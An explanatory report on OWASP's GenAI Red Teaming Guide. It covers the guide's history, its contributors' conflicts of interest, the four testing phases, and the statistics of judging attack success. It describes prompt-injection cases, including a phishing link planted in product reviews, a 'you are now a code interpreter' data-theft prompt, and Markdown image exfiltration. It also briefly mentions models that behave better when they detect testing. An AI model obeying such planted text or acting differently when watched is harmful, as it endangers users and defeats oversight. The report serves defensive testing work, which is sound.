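# The OWASP GenAI Red Teaming Guide

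## What the Guide is and what it counts as red-teaming

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* is a free 76-page document on testing systems built around generative AI by attacking them. Generative AI means models that produce new content, such as text, images, code or plans of action. OWASP, a software-security non-profit, released version 1.0 in January 2025 for security staff, machine-learning engineers, risk managers and executives. The licence lets anyone copy or adapt the document, even for profit. Testing has four phases, starting with the model on its own and ending with the live system and its users. The Guide's definition of red-teaming covers hacking, offensive output, bias and factual error, whereas many security professionals use the term only for hacking.

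### OWASP and the basic terms

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) began in December 2001 and became a US non-profit in April 2004. It has more than 250 local chapters, and its community-led projects produce free code, documentation and standards. One of these is the Top 10, a list of serious risks in web applications. OWASP published a counterpart for applications that use language models in 2023, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, and has revised it since, most recently in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). The current edition ranks prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. A security executive quoted by OWASP (2026) at the launch called it the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of real incidents. When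 work on the Guide began, the list it drew on therefore rested mainly on practitioners' judgement.

*How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, traces the term "red-teaming" to American war games that set "blue teams" against an enemy "red team". In cybersecurity, it came to mean skilled hackers trying to break into a particular target. Penetration testing is similar but more methodical. Penetration testers look for as many weaknesses as they can within an agreed scope, and the client's IT staff usually know about the work. A red team pursues an objective by stealth, so it also tests whether anyone notices the attack.

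The Guide uses "large language model" (LLM) for any model that accepts varied input and generates new content, not just one that takes in and produces language. An image generator therefore counts as an LLM. The Guide recognizes that this usage is loose and considers "large multi-modal model", "large action model" and "large transformer model". It settles on "LLM" because it judges that, for a red team, the similarities outweigh the differences.

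Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. A guardrail is a control, such as a filter or a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), meant to keep a model's behaviour within limits. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and gives them to a model to answer from. An attacker can exploit this by putting a phishing link in a product review so that the model repeats the link in a summary. An agent is a system that uses a model to choose actions and carries them out with tools.

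### How the Guide was made

Krishna Sankar and Sandy Dunn proposed the work in June 2024. The Top 10 listed the risks to worry about, and they wanted to explain how to test for them. In *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation Guidelines Initiative*, Sankar and Dunn (2024) wrote that AI red-teaming was "still a black art", with no standard methods, tests or ways to interpret the results. They planned a short guide for security chiefs, governance checklists, best practices, and a collection of metrics, datasets and test prompts. A colleague, Scott, had already warned them about scope creep.

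OWASP recruited volunteers in September through a call, OWASP's *Red Teaming* (2024), addressed to "AI hackers, tech wizards, and code sorcerers". It gave two policy reasons for the timing: President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the European Union's AI Act, both of which had put adversarial testing of AI on regulators' agendas. OWASP also presented itself as a neutral organisation open to any expert who wanted to contribute.

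Drafting meetings started on 18 September. The working group's slides, OWASP's *AI Red Teaming Initiative* (2024), include advice from "Steve", very probably Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM Top 10. He advised keeping the first version tight, because many others were working on the same subject and an early release was better than a late one. Contributors were told not to worry about wording, overlap or even relevance, and to "just write whatever you think is needed"; the organiser would merge the pieces. The timetable of 15 November scheduled publication for 12 March 2025. The Guide came out seven weeks early, on 22 January, with 23 January on its cover.

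The Guide shows signs of haste in places. A list of eighteen monitoring practices includes three entries twice, the table of tools lists the same program under two names, and a cross-reference on continuous monitoring points to the wrong appendix. These are small faults, and OWASP asked readers at the launch whether any sections felt redundant or missing. Still, the Guide is best read as a compilation by many contributors, which is roughly how the slides describe it.

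### Contributors, sponsors and neutrality

The acknowledgements name 27 contributors and 4 reviewers, but not their employers. Sankar and Dunn led the team. The reviewers included Wilson, Sonu Kumar and Scott Clinton, who co-founded and chairs OWASP's generative AI security project. Jason Ross is a product security principal at Salesforce, according to OWASP's *Red Teaming* page. Ross and Kumar later became leaders of the initiative, according to OWASP. Behnaz Karimi works at Accenture, according to the contributor list of the OWASP AI Exchange, a sister project. Emmanuel Guilherme Junior is a senior IT auditor, according to CyberRisk Alliance.

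The Guide lists companies that sponsor the project, whose money goes towards operating and outreach costs. It also lists more than 100 "supporters", including Microsoft, Google, Salesforce and Accenture, who lend expertise or resources. The Guide claims that the project keeps a "vendor neutral and unbiased approach" and that sponsors get recognition but no special role in governance.

That claim concerns sponsors, but contributors have business interests too, and Ian Webster is the clearest case. He is co-founder and chief executive of Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing AI applications and lists him on its site as an OWASP red-teaming contributor. OpenAI (2026) noted his role when it announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, and the purchase has since gone through, according to SANS's *SEC595* course page. The Guide's table of about thirty tools includes Promptfoo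 and another testing tool, DeepEval, with a warning that DeepEval's red-teaming component is an "unlicensed wrapper" around a Promptfoo service and may stop working without notice. The warning links to the relevant line of code and may well be correct. Nothing shows who wrote it, but the Guide does not disclose that one contributor ran the company the comparison favours.

Other links are weaker. Dunn joined SplxAI, which is also in the table, as chief information security officer, but SplxAI (2025) announced this in late March, two months after the Guide was published. Evgeniy Kokuykin heads HiveTrace, which builds guardrails and red-teaming tools, according to CyberRisk Alliance's *Evgeniy Kokuykin*, but the table does not name HiveTrace. People who know how to attack AI systems tend to work for companies that sell the service, so some overlap was hard to avoid, but OWASP could have printed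 affiliations. The table is an alphabetical directory open to any maker who applies, so it can't replace a comparison of the tools.

### The definition and its three goals

The Guide defines generative AI red-teaming as a structured method that combines human expertise with automation and AI tools to find weaknesses in any system with generative AI components. These weaknesses may concern users' safety, the operator's security, the trust of users and partners, or the system's performance. Six pages later, the Guide shortens this list to a "triad" of the operator's security, users' safety and users' trust, leaving out partners' trust and performance. It says that the triad maps directly onto five qualities wanted in a language model (harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty, fairness and creativity), but doesn't say which part of the triad corresponds to which quality.

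Security protects the organisation that runs the system, and Sankar and Dunn tied it to the traditional aims of keeping data confidential, intact and available. Safety protects the user, who may get abusive or biased replies. Trust concerns whether the user can rely on the system's output, so a false answer counts as a finding even if nobody attacked the system.

No part of the triad covers people outside the exchange, such as the recipient of a phishing message written with the model's help. This gap is more in the definition than in the tests, since the checklists include attempts to get a model to produce exploit code and extremist content. The chapter on company practice also describes an unnamed organisation that treats "risks to third parties" as one of its two main categories.

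The Guide then sorts the risks into three categories, which follow the triad closely:

- Security, privacy and robustness: prompt injection, data leakage, privacy violations, and poisoning of the data a model learns from.
- Toxicity, harmful content and interaction: hate, abuse, profanity, "egregious conversations" and biased responses.
- Bias, content integrity and misinformation: false or irrelevant answers, answers without support in the source documents, and hallucinations, meaning confident statements of things that are not so.

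The categories overlap. Bias and robustness each appear in two of them, and the introduction has a different list of six, including one for agents. The Guide treats hallucination more carefully than its headings suggest, allowing that it may be useful in some settings. Sankar and Dunn had made this point in the 2024 proposal, where they gave drug discovery and marketing as examples and argued that a catch-all guardrail against hallucination would be a mistake. Whether an invented answer is a fault therefore depends on what the application is for.

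### The model as an adversary

In a conventional exercise, the adversary is a person attacking a system. The Guide also counts the model and its output as adversaries. It directs testers to play the affected user as well as the attacker.

The chapter on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong before testing starts, has examples of both. In one, an attacker tells a chatbot that it is now a code interpreter and should write a script to pull user data from the database. The model is the target of this attack, or at most a means of carrying it out. In another, a developer asks for help with securing an application and gets code with a hidden backdoor. This can happen without an outside attacker, and the harm comes only from the model's answer.

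"Adversary" is an odd word for a model that, according to the Guide, "may unintentionally generate malicious or insecure code". An adversary ordinarily has aims and adapts to the defence, so the Guide's description is closer to a hazard. Using the word this broadly does have a practical effect, since a team that looks only for intruders would never test the developer's request.

The Guide lists four ways GenAI red-teaming differs from traditional red-teaming. Testing covers social harms such as bias as well as technical weaknesses. It requires large and varied datasets, and it requires statistics because the same prompt can produce different outputs. It is also harder to tell a successful attack from the model's normal variation. The 2024 proposal had a different set of four. One of them, since dropped, was that the results go largely to AI engineers, who retrain the model or adjust its guardrails,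 whereas a traditional red team's report leads to stronger defences.

GenAI red-teaming has much in common with traditional red-teaming. Both kinds of team study how a system should work and how it could be misused, and they examine every layer from hardware to application logic. They imitate attackers, exploit weaknesses to see how much damage follows, check existing defences, and escalate findings through the organisation's usual channels. Other people normally fix the problems. GenAI red-teaming also keeps the usual sequence of a network intrusion, from reconnaissance through privilege escalation to data theft, and adds AI-specific steps.

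### Whether it is still red-teaming

Security practitioners often use the term "red-teaming" more narrowly than the Guide does. HackerOne's *AI Red Teaming Explained by AI Red Teamers* reports the hacker Rez0's view that experts usually mean attacks on real applications with AI features, and it expressly excludes "testing whether a standalone model follows ethical rules". Under that definition, much of the Guide's first phase would not count as red-teaming. HackerOne sells security testing and is listed as a supporter of the Guide. Usage also varies within OWASP. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* accepts that red-teaming can go beyond security but mostly covers security. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* found at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference that the phrase had become shorthand for "prompt-based adversarial testing", which would exclude attacks on the surrounding software.

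The serious objection is about competence and evidence, not vocabulary. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, describes how the boundaries between red-teaming, algorithm auditing and content moderation have blurred, although the jobs require different skills. Someone who can steal credentials through a badly configured plugin may have no idea how to measure whether a chatbot gives worse career advice to speakers of African American English, a kind of bias the Guide asks teams to test for. The two tasks also require different evidence. One successful attack is enough to prove a weakness, but an auditor needs a representative sample, because prompts chosen to provoke a failure reveal little about how often ordinary users will meet it.

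Another concern is how companies use such a broad term. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, accepted red-teaming as a valuable "big-tent idea" but argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) found no consensus on its scope, structure or criteria, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that the term's broad sense makes it hard even to frame an argument about red-teaming. These criticisms are not aimed at the Guide specifically, but its definition is about as broad as any.

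Sankar and Dunn's proposal describes evaluations, the systematic scoring of a model's answers, as an integral part of AI red-teaming. It uses attacks only for the security goal and evaluations for safety and trust. A colleague, John Sotiropoulos, had stressed to them that looking for new vulnerabilities is a different activity from scoring a model, because vulnerabilities will keep emerging however much developers improve it. Sankar and Dunn kept both in the same exercise because a red team can use existing evaluations as a baseline and then test the whole application, including how retrieval, permissions and the model's behaviour interact.

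One of the Guide's examples supports testing the whole system as well as the model. Exploits against Microsoft's Copilot assistant, shown at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, mostly used weak search permissions to get at sensitive data rather than targeting the model. Scoring the model's answers in isolation would have missed this, and a network tester might not have thought of a polite request in plain English as an attack. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's own red team also favors testing complete systems over model-level benchmarks. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* likewise holds that thorough testing has to address both safety and security.

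The Guide allows separate expert teams, with responsible AI specialists testing for bias and toxicity and security specialists testing for backdoors and poisoning. It says everyone involved must first agree on scope and objectives "to avoid miscommunication". Its best practices include distinguishing ethical implications from "genuine security risks", which is slightly at odds with calling both kinds of testing red-teaming.

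The Guide's definition of red-teaming works well for a team planning a test, but poorly for a customer or regulator reading about one afterwards. A company could run a bias benchmark or hire hackers for a week and truthfully call either one red-teaming, so readers learn very little from the term unless the company also publishes the test's scope.

### What "alignment" means in the Guide

The Guide mostly uses "alignment" in a more modest sense than AI safety research, where the word usually means that a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. The Guide's summary describes alignment risk as a matter of "ensuring AI outputs align with organizational values", and the chapter on scope refers to alignment with the expectations of the system's design. A bank's chatbot that starts giving medical advice would be misaligned in the Guide's sense.

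The Guide's appendix on metrics narrows the scope further by proposing to evaluate alignment with a "triad" of questions: whether the answer is relevant to the query, whether the retrieved documents are relevant, and whether those documents support the answer. These questions measure how well a RAG system retrieves and summarises. A system would do well on all three if it faithfully summarised a document full of dangerous instructions for a user who had asked for them.

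The checklists go somewhat beyond this. They include attempts to break a model's safety training, tests of "value alignment boundaries", and, for agents, attempts by an attacker to change the system's goals. Nearly all of these start with someone trying to make the model misbehave. None deals with a model that has acquired an unwanted goal in training, or with one that recognises a test and behaves better during it. If a model did the latter, a clean result on any of the guide's tests might not carry over to ordinary use. Two of the guide's recommendations, though made for other reasons, could help with this. Test environments that closely resemble real deployment would give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, and monitoring live systems, which an appendix covers, might catch such behaviour later.

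## The four phases of testing

The Guide divides its testing blueprint into four phases: model, implementation, system and runtime. Each phase has a checklist, and together the checklists have more than 200 entries. Few teams could work through all of them for every application. At the launch, OWASP advised readers to identify the threats most relevant to their own use before turning to the blueprint.

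### Strategy and threat modelling

The Guide sets the testing within an eight-step strategy inspired by PASTA (Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis), a risk-centred threat-modelling method. A team ranks its applications by the damage a failure could do, gets legal, risk and security staff to agree on metrics and escalation, and decides how much inside knowledge the testers should have. It then sets objectives, builds a threat model, studies the model and the application's parts, attacks them, and reports the risks with recommended fixes.

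Getting everyone's agreement can limit the testing. *Organization Matters* found that red teams often have to negotiate their plans with developers and clients, whose priorities limit the scope. Early review by the defenders can also narrow what the testers try, even if nobody intends it. A team following the Guide would do well to agree on scope and escalation with these people but keep the details of its attacks to itself.

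The Guide's threat model uses four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a 2020 statement by security practitioners. They ask what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. The strategy chapter uses a different set of four. It splits "what can go wrong" into separate questions about security and trustworthiness, which suits the Guide's broad definition of red-teaming, but it omits the question about whether the work was good enough.

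The Guide describes a scenario in which a phishing link is planted in a product review. If a shopping assistant repeats the link when it summarises the reviews, a customer who clicks on it may lose a password or pick up malware. The Guide doesn't follow this scenario through the four phases, but testers would find something different in each one.

In this attack, the review may contain only the link, which the assistant spreads by summarising the review faithfully. If the review also contains instructions to the model, it is a prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes attackers using such instructions to promote a product or discredit its rivals. A defence that only detects instructions would miss a review with only the link.

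### Model

The model phase tests the model before the operator adds its own guardrails, documents and tools. Testers check whether the model gives biased or toxic answers or helps with cyberattacks, and they look for ways around its safety training. They also check how it handles unusual input and whether an outsider can extract personal data, training data or the model's internal parameters. The overview of the phase also covers whether the model comes from the source its supplier claims, contains malware, or was trained on tampered data.

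A fault in the model can affect every application built on it, so it makes sense to look for faults early. Automated tools help, since most of those the Guide lists specialise in standalone models or web interfaces. Testers can then check whether attacks that work on the model alone also work on the complete system. The Guide also points out that some later tests don't need the model. To test a content filter, for example, it may be quicker to write harmful examples by hand than to get the model to produce them.

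The overview lists deliverables only for this phase. They are a report on weaknesses in the model's development, an assessment of its robustness, an evaluation of its built-in defences, a risk assessment, and an analysis of ethics and bias.

For the shopping assistant, testers would give the model a batch of reviews, some with harmless stand-in links, and count how often a link appeared in the summary. They could also rewrite one review in several dialects and check whether the model gave some versions less weight, since the Guide asks for comparisons of this kind.

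The fix at this layer is to train the model to ignore instructions in reviews and to leave out links. A shop that rents its model from a supplier usually can't do much retraining, so it would have to choose another model or rely on the later layers. Leaving out links is also a requirement of this particular shop. A general-purpose model may reasonably fail it, because users often want links from a document repeated.

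### Implementation

The implementation phase tests what the operator puts around the model, including the system prompt, content filters, retrieved data, users' access rights and the tools the model can call. Two companies can get very different results with the same model if one gives it a narrow task and clean documents while the other connects it to all its systems. Operators can change most of these parts without changing the model, so testing them separately shows which faults operators can fix themselves.

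The checklist includes attempts to use different languages to get past filters, corrupt the documents a RAG system retrieves, and use a tool without permission. The Guide doesn't specify a deliverable. A useful one would list each control, the attacks that got past it, and the data or tools the attacker could then reach.

Testers of the shopping assistant would ask how the planted review got into the retrieval data, whether a filter examined it on the way, and whether it could influence summaries of other products. *Design Patterns* works through a very similar product recommender and compares three designs:

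- The model reads all the raw reviews together. This takes no effort from the customer but is highly susceptible to prompt injection.
- The model cites a review for each advantage or drawback. Customers can then check its claims, but they have to read the citations, and they may not notice that the model has unfairly passed over another product.
- A separate model call reduces each review to fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and the system adds up the results. A malicious review can then affect only its own entry, but somebody has to choose the categories in advance.

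*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) goes further with a shopping agent. An isolated model turns each review into two whole numbers that rate how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The numbers can't carry a link or an instruction, but a dishonest review can still earn a high score. The shop also loses the written detail that made summaries useful. Fixed categories look like the better compromise for an assistant that summarises.

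### System

The system phase covers the rest of the application: servers, databases, software libraries, suppliers and every component that receives the model's output. Much of this is ordinary security testing. Testers look for tampered software packages, requests that inflate the operator's bill (which the Guide calls "denial of wallet"), and ways to run unauthorised code. They also examine how an error in one component spreads to others. The phase needs separate attention because harmless text can become dangerous when another program acts on it. Testers should report which components are vulnerable and where the model's output goes.

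In the example, the other program is the shop's web page. The model only produces a web address as text, and the page turns it into a link that a customer can click. The fix is URL sanitization, which means checking web addresses and removing unsafe ones before the page displays them.

The Guide argues for combining this with output control in the model. Its example is the "Image Markdown Vulnerability", which it doesn't explain. Markdown is a simple way of writing links and images as text. If a model's answer contains an image address and the application loads the image automatically, the request can carry private data to an attacker's server without the user clicking anything. A phishing link needs a click, but the same two controls apply.

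The argument is good because the controls fail in different ways. Training makes a model less likely to repeat a bad link but can't guarantee it won't. A sanitizer applies a fixed rule, but it checks only addresses, so it won't stop a malicious review from making the model praise a bad product. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes both controls in Gemini. Google trains the models on adversarial data and checks links with Safe Browsing, its service for detecting dangerous sites. When Gemini summarises an email thread containing an unsafe link, the user sees "suspicious link removed" in place of the link. Microsoft (2025) likewise combines hardened system prompts with fixed rules that block known ways of leaking data.

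Fixed rules are also quicker to change than models. According to Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Google can update URL sanitization through a configuration change faster than it can retrain a model. A shop's assistant rarely needs to link to other sites, so the shop could be stricter than Google and remove every external URL, including those of phishing sites too new for any service to recognise.

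The Guide notes that testing at both levels also helps a team distinguish theoretical risks from operational ones. If the model often repeats links but the page always removes them, customers using that page are safe from this attack. The team should still record the model's fault, because the shop might later send the same summaries in marketing emails, which wouldn't pass through the page's sanitizer.

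### Runtime

In the runtime phase, testers examine the system in use, as it interacts with people and other AI systems. They check whether staff trust its output too readily, whether work gets lost when it passes between AI and humans, and what happens when one model's mistake becomes another's input. They also check whether the operator can trace an action back to the input that caused it. Prompting the model in a laboratory would reveal little of this, because the outcome depends on people and procedures.

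At the shop, a customer might ask the support desk about the suspicious link, and an employee who assumes the company's own assistant must be right could say the link is safe. Testers would also check whether anyone could trace the summary to the planted review, take the review down and find other summaries that had used it. The fixes at this layer are staff training, logs that connect each summary to its sources, and a quick way to switch the assistant off. The Guide again doesn't specify a deliverable, but a list of gaps in human checks and logging would be the natural one.

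*Design Patterns* describes its product recommender as "not even an agent", because it only summarises. It would become one if the shop let it place orders, and a planted review might then cause a purchase without the customer ever seeing a link. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), red teams look for harmful text from a language model but harmful actions from an agent. An agent that replies politely while leaking data through a tool would pass a test that checks only its text.

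The Guide's last appendix has twelve tasks for testing agents, which fall into four kinds:

- Authority and goals: whether an attacker can take over the agent's permissions, change its goals, or keep the person or program supervising it from learning about an unsafe operation.
- Information: whether invented facts, poisoned knowledge or a manipulated memory can lead the agent astray.
- Connections: whether the agent can damage physical or other critical systems, whether attackers can exploit its trust in other agents or its suppliers, and how far the damage spreads.
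- Resources and records: whether an attacker can exhaust the agent's computing power or paid quotas, and whether investigators can reconstruct its actions afterwards.

Each task has a few suggested steps and some deliverables, usually findings, logs or recommendations. This makes the appendix more practical than the main checklists, although each task gets only a short paragraph. A separate guide from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has test requirements and example prompts.

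### Where the phases overlap

The boundaries between the phases are less clear than the diagram suggests, because the overview and the checklists place some items in different phases. The model checklist includes recovering the system prompt, but the overview assigns the system prompt to implementation. A model tested in isolation has no operator's prompt to recover unless the testers supply one. The overview also places the model's origin in the model phase, but the model checklist has no entry for it. The closest match, "evaluating model source validation", is in the system checklist.

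The guide is also inconsistent about which phase covers what. Its overview puts guardrails and retrieval data in the implementation phase, but the introduction to the system checklist puts content filtering, prompt engineering and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in the system phase. Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can make, appear in the implementation, system and runtime checklists.

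Some of this repetition is useful. The model and implementation phases both include attempts to get around safety measures, and comparing the results shows how much protection the guardrails add. The Guide's chapter on techniques also recommends testing rate limits in both the application and the model service. But the checklists don't explain how the three rate-limit tests differ, so three teams might do the same work, or each might assume that another had done it. Teams can avoid this by recording which component enforces each control, who owns it, and which phase will test it.

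### The order of work

The Guide warns that teams won't carry out the four phases simultaneously "or even in a sequence". It also gives a lifecycle view with three stages. When a company acquires a model, it checks the model's origin, scans it for malware, runs benchmarks and tries to bypass its safety training. During experimentation and training, the company looks for vulnerable software and tampering with data. Once the model is serving users, the company tests for attacks on the live system and ways around its controls. This last stage draws on the implementation, system and runtime phases.

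The shop would therefore test the model before signing a contract, the review data while building the assistant, and the web page before and after launch. The team would repeat the first set of tests for each new version of the model, even if nothing else had changed.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes a longer lifecycle of seven stages, from inception to retirement. At inception, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI. For the shop, star ratings and a search box might be enough. The Guide recommends starting during design, and its chapter on scope repeats advice from NIST, the US standards agency, to consider decommissioning as well. But its lifecycle view has no tasks for design or decommissioning.

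A second view divides an exercise into eleven activities. The team sets the scope, gathers data and tools, schedules the work and runs the tests. It reports the results, holds a debrief, corrects the report where necessary and passes the risks to risk managers for remediation. It then reviews its own methods, retests the system after the fixes and reports again. All of the roughly 200 checklist entries fall under running the tests.

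*Organization Matters* identifies four linked steps in practice: forming hypotheses about risks, designing a test strategy, running the tests and proposing mitigations. The Guide's list is stronger on what happens afterwards, especially retesting, since a fix may not work or may break something else. It has no separate activity for designing the tests, and its checklists leave most of that work to the reader.

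### From checklist to procedure

OWASP opens the blueprint chapter by promising "the specific steps, techniques, and objectives" of an exercise. In the next paragraph, it concedes that it offers "a concise list of techniques rather than fully fleshed-out methodologies", and that a methodology would need more detail and examples. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber repeated the promise in its summary but left out the concession.

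The concession is the more accurate description. One entry, "evaluating unknown vulnerabilities", is broad enough to describe the whole job. Another covers tests of "thermal/mechanical prompt attacks", a term the Guide never defines. Tests of power consumption and processor use appear under a heading about escaping from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code), probably because of a formatting error. An experienced tester will recognise most of the entries and skip the odd ones, but a newcomer won't know which to skip.

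OWASP suggests that the lists "might be sufficient" for many organisations, which seems optimistic for any team without an experienced tester. The lists can show what a plan has left out, but a team still has to turn each entry it chooses into a test that someone else could repeat. The team needs to specify the version of the system, the tester's level of access, the inputs, the number of attempts, the evidence to keep and the person responsible for a fix. It also needs to decide in advance what counts as a failure, and the Guide leaves most thresholds to the organisation.

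A team could turn the entry on "knowledge base integrity controls" into a test of the shopping assistant, run on a private copy of the shop. The team would add a harmless marked link to one review, ask a fixed set of ordinary shopping questions several times each, and record whether the link appeared in the model's draft, in the filtered answer and on the page. It would then repeat the run with each defence switched off in turn. Gavish describes Google similarly running simulated attacks on whole products with and without a given defence to measure its effect. The Guide contains all the parts of such a test but spreads them across several chapters. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published 21 months later, is organised as a procedure, with eight phases from planning to remediation.

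## How the Guide decides that a test has found a fault

If the shopping assistant leaves a planted link out of one summary, that is weak evidence that it resists the attack, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and may include the link next time. OWASP therefore wants red teams to rely on statistical thresholds and continuous measurement rather than a single pass or failure.

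*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much verdicts vary by sending 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choice is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts on different runs, such as a refusal on one and full compliance on another. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, 5% to 12% did. Some of that probably came from rounding in the hardware, and some from an inconsistent automated judge. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. The percentages may not apply to much larger models, but a team can't assume its own model is steadier without checking.

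### Repeat trials and thresholds

OWASP suggests that testers repeat each adversarial prompt, since one that fails at first may work later, and change its wording slightly to see whether the result depends on particular phrases. It also suggests that the team agree on a threshold for calling a prompt a problem. When an attack works, testers should consider whether they can reproduce it.

In the Guide's example of a threshold, testers flag a prompt as potentially vulnerable if it triggers a bad response "after 15 attempts". This presumably means within 15 attempts, though it could mean only after 15 failures. In the next entry, on prompt injection, a single success can count as a sign of a vulnerability.

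If 15 is a limit on attempts, the two rules largely agree, since one success is enough for a flag and the limit only sets when the tester stops. They conflict if a team treats the threshold as a minimum success rate and dismisses a prompt that worked once in 15 tries. That would be a mistake for a security fault, because an attacker who gets a customer's address on the fifteenth try still has the address. Reproducing the attack helps to estimate its success rate and rule out a testing error, but failing to reproduce it doesn't justify closing the finding. A minimum rate makes more sense for faults that every system has to some degree, such as irrelevant answers.

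The Guide doesn't separate these cases. Appendix A, which covers metrics, also leaves guidance on thresholds and on interpreting the metrics for later, without giving a date.

### What a clean result is worth

The Guide doesn't explain the choice of 15 or include any arithmetic, so the calculation here is this report's own. If every attempt is independent and has the same probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

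| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 14 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 2,995 |

At a 5% success rate, 15 attempts have only about a 54% chance of exposing the fault. If all 15 fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 18% at 95% confidence, because a prompt with that rate would fail 15 times in a row about one time in 20. An attacker who automates 100 attempts with a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success, which is one reason to test rate limits.

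A clean result is still useful if the team reports it as an upper bound on the failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates these bounds for whole benchmarks. AdvBench, one of the datasets listed in the Guide, has 520 harmful prompts. If a model fails on none of them, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, or about one in 174, at 95% confidence. Kaur uses results like this to defend benchmarks against the view that they are nearly worthless. A clean run is strong evidence against a harm that would occur in one answer in 100, but weak evidence against one that would occur in one in 1,000, because a model with the lower rate would still pass the whole benchmark 59% of the time.

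These figures assume that trials are independent, and often they aren't. Benchmark prompts tend to come from a fairly small number of templates, and a model that refuses one prompt is likely to refuse similar ones. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts are equivalent to about 158 independent ones. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. At temperature zero, repeating a prompt 15 times mostly produces the same answer, so testers learn more from small changes of wording.

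A test can also miss a fault because the test itself is bad. Kaur recommends measuring how often the test finds the fault in a model already known to have it. Running the shopping-assistant test with every defence off would measure this. If the planted link still doesn't get through, its failure to get through with the defences on is no evidence that they work.

### Comparing attack success rates

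The Guide defines attack success rate as the percentage of adversarial inputs that exploit a vulnerability or produce unwanted behaviour, and detection rate as the percentage that the system's defences correctly flag. The two needn't add up to 100%, because the defences can miss an attack that fails or flag one that succeeds. Detection rate needs to be reported with a false positive rate, since a filter that flags every message would score 100%. The Guide mentions a false positive rate, but in a different chapter and without defining it.

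Success rates often measure different things, even when they look comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* re-examines a published comparison of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 model, in which the newer attack scored 89% and the older one 31%. The newer attack generated 392 responses to each prompt and picked the most promising, while the older one generated a single final response. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the newer attack had a large advantage even if its technique was no better.

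The researchers then sent unmodified harmful prompts to a smaller version of Llama 2, 50 times each at a high temperature. They got at least one response that counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. In another study, which used a different judge, the best of 17 specialised attack methods scored 88% on the same model. Much of the apparent success of clever attacks may therefore come from repeated attempts.

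Errors in judging can also distort the comparison. In an example from the same paper, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and an automated judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge misses more successes on one system and counts more failures as successes on the other, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The paper recommends reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

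The result also depends on whether testers count prompts or responses. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. Kaur points out that the company had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't publish how many of those were harmful. The number of harmful responses is more useful because responses are what users receive.

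A team can still use success rates to track one system over time if it keeps the prompts, judge and number of attempts the same. Customers can learn very little from a published rate of 3% if the company doesn't also disclose those details.

Most of the other metrics in Appendix A have only a one-line description. Some count the red team's activity, such as tests completed each week or tokens processed (tokens are the pieces of text a model works with). These may help justify a budget, but they don't measure safety. Others, including coherence, tonality and "Political/Moral Compass", require judgement, and the appendix doesn't provide a scale.

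### Dialect and language

Bias is harder to establish than a leaked password, because each answer may look reasonable on its own. The Guide supports its dialect comparisons by citing the preprint of *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The study covered 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The researchers adapted the "matched guise" method from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave the models tweets in African American English or Standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked for predictions about the writers. One set had 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning in both dialects. Another used unrelated tweets, because dialect and subject matter are correlated in real life.

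In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models chose conviction 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for Standard American English. For defendants already described as guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general penalty for non-standard writing couldn't explain the results. Training on human feedback made the models' explicit statements about African Americans more positive but had no clear effect on the hidden associations.

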